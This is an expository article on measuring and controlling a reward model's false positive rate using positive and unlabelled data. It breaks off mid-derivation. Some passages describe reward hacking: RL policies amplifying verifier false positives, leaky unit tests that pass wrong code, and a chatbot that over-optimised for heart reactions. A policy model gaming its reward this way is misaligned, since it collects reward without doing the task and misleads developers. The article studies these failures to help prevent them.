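# Estimating and controlling the false positive rate of a reward model when only positive examples exist

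## What a reward model decides and which errors it can make

A reward model is a machine-learned function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, which should be higher for better responses. It stands in for human judgement because people can grade only a small part of what a language model produces, whereas a function can score all of it. The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge some outputs, developers fit a reward model to those judgements, and a training algorithm then adjusts the language model (called the policy in this role) so that its outputs score higher. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual sequence, which starts with instruction tuning (training on example answers to requests) and then moves to the reward model.

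A reward model gives each response a score, and accepting every response above a threshold turns the scores into decisions. A reward model with a threshold is one kind of verifier, which is anything that returns accept or reject for a single output. A program that runs unit tests on code is another. A verifier makes an error when it rejects a good output (a false negative) or accepts a bad one (a false positive). Counting false positives requires bad outputs, and many datasets contain only good ones.

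### Three ways to train one

Most reward models learn from comparisons. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, then links the scores to the probability of each verdict:

P(y preferred to y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, y and y′ are the responses, r is the score, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of two points gives 0.88, and a lead of four gives 0.98. If y⁺ is the preferred response in a pair and y⁻ is the other, training minimises the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over all pairs. A pair adds 0.13 to this loss if the model ranks it correctly by two points, and 2.13 if the model ranks it wrongly by the same margin. The chapter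 on reward models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this as the most common type of reward model.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding five points to every score changes nethe probabilities nor the loss. *RewardUQ* (ETH Zurich, 2026), a comparison of methods for expressing a reward model's uncertainty, points out this property. The added constant can even differ between prompts, because both responses in a pair share the same prompt. A score of 3 might then mark an excellent answer to one question and a poor answer to another. Comparisons teach the model to rank responses, but they don't set a score that separates good responses from bad ones. A developer who wants to accept or reject single outputs has to get that threshold from another source.

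Labels on single outputs avoid this. Each output is labelled 1 (good) or 0 (bad), and the model learns a probability p that the output is good, with a loss of −log p on the good ones and −log(1 − p) on the bad ones. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a reward model of this type that learns from logged attempts whether a given wording of a prompt led a language model to the right answer. It also reports that such classifiers can outperform Bradley-Terry models when the annotations are noisy. Training them requires bad outputs that somebody has already found and labelled.

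The remaining route starts from demonstrations, that is, answers written by experts, with no verdicts at all. Sun and van der Schaar give the standard construction. A discriminator D, itself a classifier, learns to return values near 1 on demonstrations and near 0 on samples from the policy, and the reward is

r(y | x) = log D(y | x) − log(1 − D(y | x))

With an optimal discriminator, the reward is the logarithm of the ratio between the expert's probability of writing y and the policy's. It therefore measures resemblance to the expert relative to the policy, so a correct answer written in a way no expert used can score badly. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) applies a lightweight version in which the discriminator uses a small set of features of each response. All such methods use the policy's own samples as bad examples, although some of those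 samples may be as good as the demonstrations.

### What the scores are for

In reinforcement learning, the policy produces responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring responses more probable. One current algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to the same prompt and weights each by its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If a verifier gives one of eight responses a reward of 1 and the rest 0, the accepted response gets a weight of about +2.6 and each of the others about −0.4, whether or not the accepted response is good. Gupta and Joshi (2026) also conclude in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives.

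Reward models can also be used without training the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n responses to a prompt and the user receives the one with the highest score. Developers also filter training data by score, and they can steer a response during generation by reweighting the candidate next words. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, lists RLHF, data filtering and inference-time uses.

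By this stage, people often no longer judge the outputs. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes an RLHF run that used only the prompts from a well-known human preference data set, not the human judgments. An openly available reward model produced every reward. If that model had been wrong about some kind of output, no human label would have corrected the error during training.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a policy has produced 1,000 outputs and we know which are good. A reward model with a fixed threshold sorts them as follows.

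| | Good outputs | Bad outputs | All outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 380 | 60 | 440 |
| Rejected | 20 | 540 | 560 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

The true positive rate T is the share of good outputs that the reward model accepts, here 380/400 = 0.95. The false positive rate F is the share of bad outputs that it accepts, 60/600 = 0.10. The acceptance rate A is the share of all outputs that it accepts, 440/1,000 = 0.44. The class prior q is the share of outputs in the pool that are good, 400/1,000 = 0.40. The false discovery rate is the share of accepted outputs that are bad, 60/440, or 13.6%, and precision is the share of accepted outputs that are good, 86.4%.

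F and the false discovery rate have the same numerator and are easy to confuse, but they can differ widely. If a weaker policy produces only 100 good outputs out of 1,000, and T and F are unchanged, the same reward model accepts 95 good outputs and 90 bad ones. The false discovery rate is then 48.6%, while F is still 0.10. Someone who will use the accepted outputs cares about the false discovery rate. F is closer to a property of the reward model, although it also depends on which bad outputs the pool contains.

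The designer also chooses what counts as bad. Gupta and Joshi observe that if the designer wants valid reasoning, a correct final answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive, and a checker that compares only final answers will never detect it.

When researchers have labels for both correct and incorrect answers, they find that the two error rates vary almost independently. Gupta and Joshi collect measurements from MATH-500, a set of competition problems. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones (F = 0, T = 0.90), while a language model acting as verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones (F = 0.34, T = 0.84). In another study, AceMath-7B-RM, a learned reward model for mathematics, accepted only 2.0% of bad responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones (F = 0.02, T = 0.61). That study created its bad responses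 by artificial corruption, so the 2.0% may not apply to the mistakes a policy makes by itself. Ranking the three by T alone would put AceMath last and would not reveal that the language model verifier accepts a third of wrong answers.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) distinguish random from systematic errors. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the output is correct, for example when a reward model flips one verdict in ten at random. A systematic error also depends on some feature of the output, such as a keyword or closeness to the correct number. F stays constant during training if errors are random, but it can change if they are systematic, because the policy may come to produce the feature more often. Unit tests for code can make systematic errors. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes test suites with gaps that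 let the same wrong program pass at every attempt.

A false positive does more harm when a policy is optimised against the reward model than it does in a passive classifier. If a spam filter lets a bad message through, the mistake doesn't affect which messages arrive next. But a policy that earns reward for a bad output becomes more likely to produce others like it. A false negative withholds reward from one good output, but training can often reach another good output that passes.

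*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), which covers testing verifiers before training starts, therefore ties false positives more directly than false negatives to reward hacking (collecting reward without doing the task). The argument is strongest for systematic errors, and the evidence does not show that every false positive is worse than every false negative. In one experiment in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a policy learned to program from the verdicts of either a small or a large language model. The small verifier had high recall (another name for T) but lower precision than the large one. Gupta and Joshi report that the policy's best reward was 0.704 with the small verifier and 0.871 with the large one, so high recall was not enough. But the two verifiers differed in more than their false positives, and the paper declines to conclude that false positives are intrinsically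 more harmful.

### Confidence, and what it refers to

Several methods for handling these errors work through the reward model's own probabilities, which raises the question of whether the probabilities are right. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of the outputs to which a calibrated model assigns 0.8, about 80% are good. If only 60% are, the model is overconfident, meaning that its probabilities are too extreme. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which sorts n predictions into M bins by stated probability and computes

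ECE = Σ (|B_m| / n) × |observed frequency in B_m − mean stated probability in B_m|

where |B_m| is the number of predictions in bin m and the sum runs over all bins. *RewardUQ* applies it to Bradley-Terry models, whose probabilities concern which of two responses a person would prefer. Good calibration in that sense is compatible with any number of bad outputs above a threshold.

Calibration does not determine F, even when the probabilities are about single outputs. A model that assigns 0.40 to each of the 1,000 outputs in the table has zero calibration error, because 40% of them are good. But any threshold accepts either all of the outputs or none, so F and T are both 1 or both 0.

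Epistemic uncertainty is a model's uncertainty from limited data, and it would shrink with more data. More data of the same kind would not remove noise in the labels. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) reports that human graders differed on about 20–30% of randomly sampled preference data, mostly on prompts that were subjective, difficult or obscure. A reward model that returns 0.5 on such a pair may have learned all there is to learn about it. If the model returns 0.5 on a type of response absent from its training data, more data could reduce its uncertainty. The score alone does not distinguish the two cases.

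Overoptimisation is the stage at which further optimisation raises the reward model's score while true quality falls. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a mild case at Meta. The researchers trained a reward model to predict whether a user would give a chatbot's reply a "Love Reaction", a heart emoji. Giving this reward more weight raised the number of hearts in live tests by up to 28%, but scores for helpfulness and safety fell. When the weight was too high, the chatbot began ending replies with "Bye! Sending Love!"

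### Where data with only good examples come from

Positive-only data are common in language-model work because people keep what is good and have little reason to store the rest. Expert demonstrations are the clearest example. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) addresses how to train a reasoning policy using only questions with expert answers. Archives of approved or published material, such as customer-service replies that a supervisor released, worked solutions in a textbook, or code that reviewers merged, also usually lack the rejected drafts.

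Clicks produce positives on a far larger scale. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, study actions such as copying a response. In their model, a user copies a response when two unobserved conditions both hold, namely that the user liked it and was disposed to act on it. A copy therefore shows that both conditions held, but the absence of a copy is ambiguous, because the user may have disliked the response or liked it and simply read it. The disposition to act also varies with the situation. People copy a satisfying answer to a factual question into their notes, but rarely copy anything from an open conversation, even if they enjoyed it.

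The hearts at Meta are an extreme case, since only about 0.1% of messages received one. Han and colleagues raised the share of hearted messages in the training data to 10%, labelled all messages without a heart 0, and trained an ordinary classifier. If half of all messages were good, 998 of every 1,000 good messages would have counted as negatives. The classifier still predicted hearts well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the live rate of hearts. But predicting hearts is a different task from recognising bad replies, and the classifier sometimes penalised proper refusals of harmful requests because users seldom give refusals a heart.

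Human review also leaves negative labels missing when it covers only the better outputs. In *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) note that annotators with limited budgets concentrate on fluent or high-impact outputs and leave weak or ambiguous ones unread, so negative labels are "structurally missing". More review of the same kind would add positive labels but not the missing negative ones.

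### Positives, pools and pairs

People often describe three different kinds of data in the same words, as data "without negatives", and each permits something different.

With only positive examples, a developer can estimate T by running the reward model on good outputs held back from training. A reward model that accepts everything passes this test with T = 1. F is undefined on such data because its denominator, the number of bad outputs, is zero. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* sensibly reports a rate with a zero denominator as "N/A" rather than 0.000.

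Often the developer also has an unlabelled pool, typically a batch of the policy's own outputs, with good and bad mixed in unknown proportion. Learning a classifier from the positive examples and the pool together is called positive-unlabelled (PU) learning. The pool lets the developer also measure the acceptance rate A. In the example above, the developer would see that the reward model accepts 95% of known good outputs and 440 of the 1,000 in the pool, but could not work out that 60 of the 440 are bad without knowing q or making an assumption in its place.

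Preference pairs include rejected responses, but a rejected response is only the one the annotator liked less, and both responses may be good or both bad. If both are correct proofs, for example, the clumsier one is rejected. Counting the rejected responses that pass a threshold therefore does not give F. A similar problem arises for Zhang and colleagues, whose positives are comparisons in which a human confirmed an automated judge's verdict. They could easily create negatives by swapping the winner and the loser, but they do not treat the swapped pairs as the negative class, which for them consists of the comparisons the judge got wrong.

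## What positive examples can and cannot reveal about false positives

Suppose a developer has held back 1,000 outputs known to be good, and the reward model accepts 950 of them. If the 1,000 are a fair sample of good outputs, the true positive rate T is about 0.95. The false positive rate F remains unknown because the sample contains no bad outputs. Tuning the threshold on positives alone always favors lowering it, since accepting everything gives T = 1.

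Now add an unlabelled pool of 10,000 of the policy's own outputs, of which the reward model accepts 5,000, so A = 0.50.

### From the acceptance rate to F

Every accepted output in the pool is either good or bad. Good outputs make up a share q of the pool and the reward model accepts a fraction T of them. Bad outputs make up the remaining 1 − q, and it accepts a fraction F of those. Therefore

A = qT + (1 − q)F

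and rearranging gives

F = (A − qT) / (1 − q)  and  precision = qT / A

*Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Jain, White and Radivojac, 2017) derives both formulas this way. *Assessing Binary Classifiers Using Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Claesen, De Smet and colleagues, 2015) makes the general point that, if the known positives are a random sample of all positives, estimating any measure built from the counts of accepted and rejected outputs only requires estimating q.

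In the example, T and A are fixed and q is unknown:

| Assumed q | Good outputs in pool | Good and accepted | Bad and accepted | F | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3,000 | 2,850 | 2,150 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| 0.4 | 4,000 | 3,800 | 1,200 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 4,750 | 250 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Every row reproduces the observed 95% and 50%. At one extreme the pool contains no good outputs, all 5,000 accepted outputs are bad, and F is 0.50. At the other, q is A/T = 0.526, all 5,000 are good, and F is 0. Anything between 0 and 0.50 fits the two observed rates. (A larger q would make F negative. A developer who gets a negative F has a wrong value for q or T.)

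The upper end of that range is worth having. The formula for F can also take the form

F = A − q(T − A) / (1 − q)

If A is below T, the term after the minus sign cannot be negative, so F is at most A whatever q is. This bound applies to the bad outputs in that pool, and a later policy may produce different ones. It is most useful when the threshold is strict. If T is 0.30 and A is 0.05, F is at most 0.05. Precision could still be anything, because q could be anywhere from 0 to 0.17. The bound is nearly useless for a strong policy. If 90% of outputs are good, T is 0.95 and F is 0.10, then A is 0.865, so the developer learns only that F is at most 0.865.

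Within the range, the estimate of F depends far more on q than on sample size. The slope of F with respect to q is −(T − A)/(1 − q)², which is −1.25 at q = 0.4, so an error of 0.05 in q moves F by about 0.06. F is 0.26 if q is 0.35, and 0.13 if q is 0.45. If q is known to be 0.4, the 1,000 positives and 10,000 unlabelled outputs put F within roughly 0.02 of 0.20. A hundred times as much data would shrink that margin to 0.002 but would not narrow the range from 0 to 0.50.

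F is less sensitive to q when q is small, but precision remains sensitive to it. In *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, Elkan and Noto (2008) used 4,906 unlabelled records from a protein database. Domain knowledge suggested that perhaps 10% were positive, but manual checking had found 348, or 7%. Using 10% instead of 7% would hardly change F, but it would inflate estimated precision by about two fifths.

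### Why the data do not fix q

Suppose the pool holds 4,000 good outputs and 6,000 bad ones, and we then count 1,000 randomly chosen good outputs as bad. The positive examples and the 10,000 texts in the pool stay the same, so nothing the developer can observe has changed. But the pool now has 3,000 good outputs and 7,000 bad ones, and the bad ones are more varied. The reward model accepts 1,200 of the original bad outputs and about 950 of the reclassified ones. That is about 2,150 of 7,000, or the false positive rate of 0.31 in the table's first row.

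*Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) gives the same construction in general form, showing that if some value of q fits the data, every smaller value fits equally well. This means q is not identifiable: even infinite data would leave several values possible.

There is a ceiling, however. Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility*, give it as

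q_max = smallest value of (share of the pool in S) / (share of the positives in S)

where S ranges over all groups of outputs that appear among the positives. The accepted outputs are one such group, and they give 0.50/0.95 = 0.526. A different group may give a lower figure. If 20% of the known good outputs score above some stricter threshold but only 9% of the pool does, q cannot exceed 0.45, because otherwise the pool's good outputs alone would put more than 9% of it there. F at the original threshold is then at least 0.13.

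Looking at more groups can only lower the ceiling on q, and this raises the floor under F. It never brings the upper limit on F below A. So positives and a pool can establish that a reward model has a high false positive rate, but they can't establish that the rate is low, except through the bound F ≤ A. (Someone who searches many small groups will also find low ratios by chance, so a floor found this way needs confirming on fresh data.)

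### Assumptions that pin q down

Methods that report a single value of q rely on an added assumption. One kind of assumption is about how the positives were labelled. For example, the assumption Elkan and Noto named "selected completely at random" is that every good output has the same chance of being labelled. It also lets us use T measured on the positives as an estimate of T among the pool's good outputs.

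Language data often violate the assumption that approved outputs are a random sample of good ones, since reviewers tend to pass over awkward but correct answers. Suppose the reward model accepts 95% of the approved outputs but only 80% of all good outputs in the pool. If the share of good outputs q is 0.4 and the true false positive rate F is 0.30, the formula returns 0.20. Bekker and Davis (2018), in their survey *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, say it is natural in many applications for positives that resemble negatives to be labelled less often. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* notes that existing methods for handling this bias either need an estimate of each example's chance of being labelled or rely on overly restrictive assumptions about the labelling.

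Demonstrations by human experts violate the assumption in another way, because they don't come from the policy. If experts often use phrasings that the policy never produces, the ratio for those phrasings is zero, so the ceiling on q is zero even if every policy output is correct. The estimated F would then equal A, which is far too high.

The other assumptions concern how good and bad outputs differ. Bekker and Davis rank them by strength, and the strongest is that the classes are separable, meaning that good and bad outputs never look alike. Every output in the pool that resembles the positives is then good, and q can be found by counting them. This assumption can fail even for mathematical proofs. The text of a proof determines whether it is correct, but estimators work on a summary of the text, such as an embedding or a score, and one wrong sign can invalidate a proof while barely changing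 the summary. A method that could find the boundary between correct and incorrect proofs would already be the verifier the developer was looking for. When graders disagree about quality, even the full text doesn't separate the classes.

A weaker requirement is that an anchor set exists, meaning a recognisable kind of output that is always good. If 5% of the positives belong to the anchor set and 2% of the pool does, q is 0.02/0.05 = 0.40. Answers that exactly match an answer key are a natural candidate, but they don't qualify if the designer counts flawed reasoning as bad, because some matching answers will have been reached by luck. If a tenth of the pool's matching answers are bad, the true q is 0.36, and F in the running example is 0.25 instead of 0.20.

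Irreducibility, introduced by Blanchard and colleagues in 2010, is the weakest of the common assumptions. It requires that the distribution of bad outputs is not a mixture that includes the distribution of good outputs. This rules out the renaming trick above, so q equals its ceiling. The two classes can still overlap. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) gives the example of two normal distributions with different means, which overlap everywhere. Irreducibility holds there if the good examples vary at least as much as the bad ones, because far enough out in one direction nearly everything is good.

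For language outputs the spread may well go the other way, since there are more ways to be wrong than right. Suppose good outputs have scores with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, bad outputs have mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and q is 0.4. The density of bad outputs is then never less than about 26% of the density of good ones. By the formula that Zhu and colleagues derive, an estimator that assumes irreducibility converges to

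q + (1 − q) × 0.26 = 0.55

At a threshold with T = 0.95, the true F is 0.43, but the estimate converges to 0.25. When the positives are a fair sample and only irreducibility fails, the estimate of q is always too high and the estimate of F is always too low.

Irreducibility requires some kind of output whose chance of being good comes arbitrarily close to 1. Zhu and colleagues describe three real cases where it fails, including radiation detection, where background radiation covers every energy that the source of interest emits, and marketing, where no customer profile makes a purchase certain. Marketing looks closest to language, because it is hard to name measurable features of an essay that guarantee it has no factual errors.

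Their correction uses outside knowledge of how often outputs in some group are good. If an annotator can label everything in the group and finds that the share of good outputs peaks at 90%, then the true q is 0.9 times the smallest ratio of pool to positives within that group. Even with a loose upper limit on that percentage, the corrected estimate of q is never worse than the uncorrected one. But the annotator has to find some bad outputs to supply the percentage, so the correction amounts to a small audit.

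No amount of positive and unlabelled data can substitute for such knowledge. *Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence* (2026) describes irreducibility and anchor conditions as assumptions about unobserved components that cannot be tested directly. It also notes that positives and an unlabelled pool determine at most the ceiling on q.

### What a classifier of labelled against unlabelled outputs estimates

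A common shortcut is to train an ordinary classifier with the known good outputs as one class and the unlabelled outputs as the other. Elkan and Noto worked out what its probabilities mean. Let s = 1 if an output carries a label and y = 1 if it is good, and let c be the probability that a good output carries a label. If labels fall completely at random among good outputs,

P(s = 1 | x) = c × P(y = 1 | x)

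because an output must be good to have a label, and a good output has one with probability c. The classifier estimates the left-hand side. If c is 0.2, an output that is certainly good gets 0.2, and a developer who applies the usual threshold of 0.5 will reject everything. Dividing by c restores the probability that an output is good, and 0.1 is the threshold that corresponds to an even chance. The ranking of outputs is correct without any rescaling.

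To estimate c, Elkan and Noto average the classifier's output over labelled examples it was not trained on. In a demonstration with 500 positive and 1,000 negative points, where a fifth of the positives had labels, the average over 20 held-out labelled examples was 0.1928, close to the true value of 0.2. Dividing the share of points that were labelled by this estimate gives a q of 0.346, compared with a true value of 0.333. The averaging step assumes separable classes, meaning that each labelled example was certain to be good given its features. If good and bad overlap, the average falls below c, which again makes q too high and F too low.

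This route to q is only open when the labelled examples come out of the same batch as the unlabelled ones. If someone collected the positives separately, their number says nothing about how common good outputs are. The rescaling then takes a different form, which Jain, White and Radivojac (2016), in *Estimating the class prior and posterior from noisy positives and unlabeled data*, derive. For clean positives it is

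P(y = 1 | x) = q × (n_U / n_P) × g(x) / (1 − g(x))

where g(x) is the classifier's output and n_P and n_U are the numbers of positive and unlabelled training examples. With 1,000 positives, 10,000 unlabelled outputs and q = 0.4, an output of g = 0.1 means a 44% chance of being good. With q = 0.3 it means 33%. The discriminator trained on expert demonstrations is a classifier of this type, and its reward is the logarithm of g/(1 − g), so it ranks outputs without setting the point at which they become acceptable.

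Mixing up the two ways of collecting data can make an estimate of F badly wrong. Suppose a policy writes 10,000 outputs, 4,000 of them good, and reviewers approve a random half of the good ones and move them to an archive. The remaining 8,000 include 2,000 good outputs, so q among them is 0.25. If T is 0.95 and F is 0.20, the reward model accepts 3,100 of the 8,000, and A is 0.3875. A developer who combines this A with q = 0.4, which is correct for all 10,000 outputs, estimates F at about 0.01 instead of 0.20.

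Returning the approved outputs to the pool before measuring A removes the error. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same mismatch also harms training. Putting the positives back among the unlabelled examples raised one standard method's accuracy on an image classification task from 80.2% to 85.9%.

### Wrong labels among the positives

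Archives of approved material contain mistakes. Let b be the share of the supposed positives that really are good, and let T′ be the acceptance rate measured on all of them. Then T′ = bT + (1 − b)F, and solving this together with the equation for A gives the correction by Jain and colleagues:

T = [(1 − q)T′ − (1 − b)A] / (b − q)
F = (bA − qT′) / (b − q)

In the running example with q = 0.4, correcting for 5% wrong labels lowers the estimate of F from 0.20 to 0.17 and raises the estimate of T from 0.95 to 0.99, because most of the outputs labeled good that the reward model rejected were actually bad. If q is known and the reward model accepts good outputs more often than bad ones, ignoring wrong labels overstates F, so the error is at least in the cautious direction.

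The correction may be unnecessary when q is estimated from the same contaminated positives. The pool is a mixture of those positives, with weight q/b, and bad outputs, so under irreducibility an estimator of q converges to q/b, which is 0.42 here. Putting 0.42 and the uncorrected 0.95 into the simple formula gives the correct F, 0.17. The estimated precision is slightly too high, at 0.80 instead of 0.79, and the estimate of q is still wrong.

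### How the correction performed on twelve data sets

Jain and colleagues tested their correction on twelve public data sets with complete labels, so they could compare each estimate with the true value. They hid the labels, drew up to 1,000 positives at random and used up to 10,000 other examples as the pool, repeating this fifty times. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random positive outranks a random negative, and the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across thresholds. Both areas range from 0 to 1. They did not report F at a fixed threshold. The table gives the mean absolute error when all the positive labels were correct.

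| Measure | Unlabelled counted as bad | Corrected, true q | Corrected, estimated q |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROC area, average of 12 data sets | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| ROC area, Bank data set | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Precision-recall area, average of 12 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Precision-recall area, Bank data set | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.38 |

With the true q, the correction works well, as the algebra implies. With an estimated q, most of the gain in ROC area remains, but the average error in the precision-recall area triples. The paper concludes that corrected measures were uniformly more accurate than uncorrected ones, but its results for Bank contradict this. The true q for Bank was just under 0.10, the estimates were off by 0.24 on average, and the corrected figures were less accurate than the uncorrected ones. Corrections with an estimated q also tended to overstate classifiers' performance, as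 one would expect if the estimator finds only an upper bound on q.

A small error in the ROC area is weak evidence that q was right. On the Pageblock data set, the estimate of q was off by 0.41 but the ROC area by only 0.02, probably because the true area was 0.97 and an inflated estimate could not exceed it by much. The test also favoured the method in a way that matters for language data, because the researchers drew the positives at random from all positives, which guaranteed that the labelling assumption held.

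### Choosing between models without negatives

A developer may only need to know which of two reward models is better, which takes less information. If both thresholds are set to give the same T, the model with the lower acceptance rate on the pool has the lower F, whatever q is. If T differs, Bekker and Davis describe a score, T²/A, that can be computed without q. It is high when precision and T are both high, so it doesn't measure F alone.

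Wang, Wu and colleagues studied model selection for seventeen positive-unlabelled (PU) learning algorithms on four data sets. Many earlier papers had tuned their methods on validation data with true negatives, which a real user of PU learning would not have. The study compares that practice with two substitutes. The first, proxy accuracy, is 2qT + 1 − A, where q is the share of positives in the unlabelled data, T is the share of positives the model accepts, and A is the share of unlabelled examples it accepts. Proxy accuracy exceeds true accuracy by q, so it ranks models correctly, but the developer must know q to compute it. The second, proxy AUC, is the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random unlabelled example. In expectation, it ranks models in the same order as their true AUC, and it doesn't require q.

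For many algorithms, selecting models with substitute metrics instead of true labels lowers accuracy only slightly. On an image task, the best algorithm reached 87.1% accuracy when selected by proxy accuracy, and would have reached 88.5% with true labels. But another algorithm, Holistic-PU, dropped from 81.8% with true labels to 50.2% with proxy accuracy, about the same as random guessing.

Proxy AUC made these poor selections because it ignores the threshold, which affects F. On the same task, it selected a version of an algorithm called P3MIX-E that ranked images well, with an ROC area of 0.93, but had an accuracy of exactly 50%. That version's other scores match those of a classifier that accepts every image, for which F is 1. On another image set, it selected a version of an algorithm called VPU that had an ROC area of 0.82 but accepted almost no positives. The developer would have noticed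 both failures by looking at T and A, which were already available. With a less extreme threshold, F could have been 0.3 when the developer believed it was 0.1, and T and A would not have shown the error.

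## Learning a reward from good examples and unlabelled outputs

The equation A = qT + (1 − q)F, which describes a finished reward model, can also be used to train one from demonstrations and the policy's own outputs, without anyone labelling the bad outputs. Researchers first applied this idea to robots in 2019, as an alternative to treating everything the policy produces as bad. Recent work on language models still often starts from the older approach.

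### What a discriminator learns

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, alternates between training a discriminator D to tell expert demonstrations from the policy's samples and training the policy to produce outputs that D scores highly. Let μ(x) be the density of an output x among the demonstrations and π(x) its density among the policy's samples. If the two sources have equal weight, training maximises

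μ(x) log D(x) + π(x) log(1 − D(x))

at every x. Setting the derivative to zero gives μ(x)/D(x) = π(x)/(1 − D(x)), and therefore

D*(x) = μ(x) / (μ(x) + π(x))

Wiliński and colleagues give the same optimum for their language-model version. This optimum, D*, is the probability that x came from the expert rather than the policy. Unless everything the policy produces is bad, this differs from the probability that x is good.

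Suppose the demonstrations are a fair sample of good outputs, and a fraction q of the policy's outputs are good. For a kind of output that is always good, π(x) = qμ(x). The optimal discriminator's value there is D* = 1/(1 + q), so the usual reward, log D − log(1 − D), equals log(1/q).

| Share of good policy outputs, q | D* on a faultless output | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 2.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
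| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The output is equally good in every row, and its reward falls only because the policy produces more outputs like it. Once the policy matches the expert, D* is one half everywhere, so the reward no longer distinguishes between outputs.

In this idealised case the ranking stays correct, because outputs that are always bad still get D* = 0. Real discriminators learn from finite samples, and they can learn to recognise where an output came from instead of how good it is. Suppose there are 1,000 demonstrations, labelled 1, and 1,000 policy outputs, labelled 0. If 10% of the policy's outputs are good (q = 0.1), a discriminator that judges quality perfectly matches the labels of all the demonstrations and 900 of the policy's outputs, for an accuracy of 95%. If q = 0.9, its accuracy is only 55%, because 900 good outputs are labelled 0. A discriminator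 that recognises the source, from the lighting in a video or a habitual phrase in a text, can reach 100% in both cases. Training therefore favours features unrelated to quality more strongly as the policy improves.

A discriminator that has learned to recognize where an output came from, rather than whether it is good, rejects nearly everything the policy produces. Its false positive rate F and true positive rate T are therefore both low on policy outputs. A developer who measured T on the training demonstrations would not notice the low T, because the demonstrations still score well.

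### Rewriting the risk on bad outputs

Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, proposed treating the policy's outputs as an unlabelled mixture. The aim is then to separate success from failure, using demonstrations as examples of success. If labelled failures existed, an ordinary classifier would minimise

risk = q × L(good → 1) + (1 − q) × L(bad → 0)

Here L(good → 1) is the average loss on good outputs when the target is 1, and L(bad → 0) is the average loss on bad outputs when the target is 0. Nobody can compute the second average without bad outputs. But the pool consists of good outputs with weight q and bad ones with weight 1 − q, so giving every output in it the target 0 produces the average loss

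L(pool → 0) = q × L(good → 0) + (1 − q) × L(bad → 0)

The demonstrations supply L(good → 0), the loss that good outputs would incur if their target were 0. Rearranging gives the missing term:

(1 − q) × L(bad → 0) = L(pool → 0) − q × L(good → 0)

Substituting this into the first formula gives the positive-unlabelled (PU) risk:

PU risk = q × L(good → 1) + [L(pool → 0) − q × L(good → 0)]

If the loss counts mistakes, L(pool → 0) is the acceptance rate A and L(good → 0) is T, so the bracket equals A − qT, or (1 − q)F. With the earlier values of q = 0.4, T = 0.95 and A = 0.50, it is 0.12, which corresponds to F = 0.20. The training loss therefore contains an estimate of the false positive rate, which is only as accurate as the value of q used.

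Even with the correct q, minimising the PU risk doesn't keep F low, because the loss weights F by only 1 − q. Suppose 90% of the pool is good, so q = 0.9. A classifier with T = 0.98 and F = 0.50 has a risk of 0.068, while one with T = 0.90 and F = 0.05 has a risk of 0.095. Training therefore favours the first classifier, even though it accepts half of all bad outputs.

### Why deep networks need a non-negative version

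The PU risk computed from samples is unbiased for a fixed classifier, but Xu and Denil explain that its guarantees fail when the classifier is as flexible as a deep network. Such a network can memorise its training data and return 1 on every demonstration and 0 on every output in the pool, including the good ones. If the loss counts mistakes and q is 0.4, the bracket becomes 0 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.4. F would then be −0.67, which is impossible because F cannot be negative.

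The logarithmic loss makes this worse because it has no upper limit. A network that returns 0.99 on the demonstrations and 0.01 on the pool has a PU risk of about −1.83. If it returns 0.9999 and 0.0001 instead, the risk falls to −3.68. Training can keep lowering the risk indefinitely without making the network any better at recognising bad outputs.

Kiryo and colleagues had proposed a repair in 2017, which Xu and Denil adopted. Since the bracket stands for a loss on bad outputs, its true value cannot be negative, and the non-negative PU risk imposes a floor:

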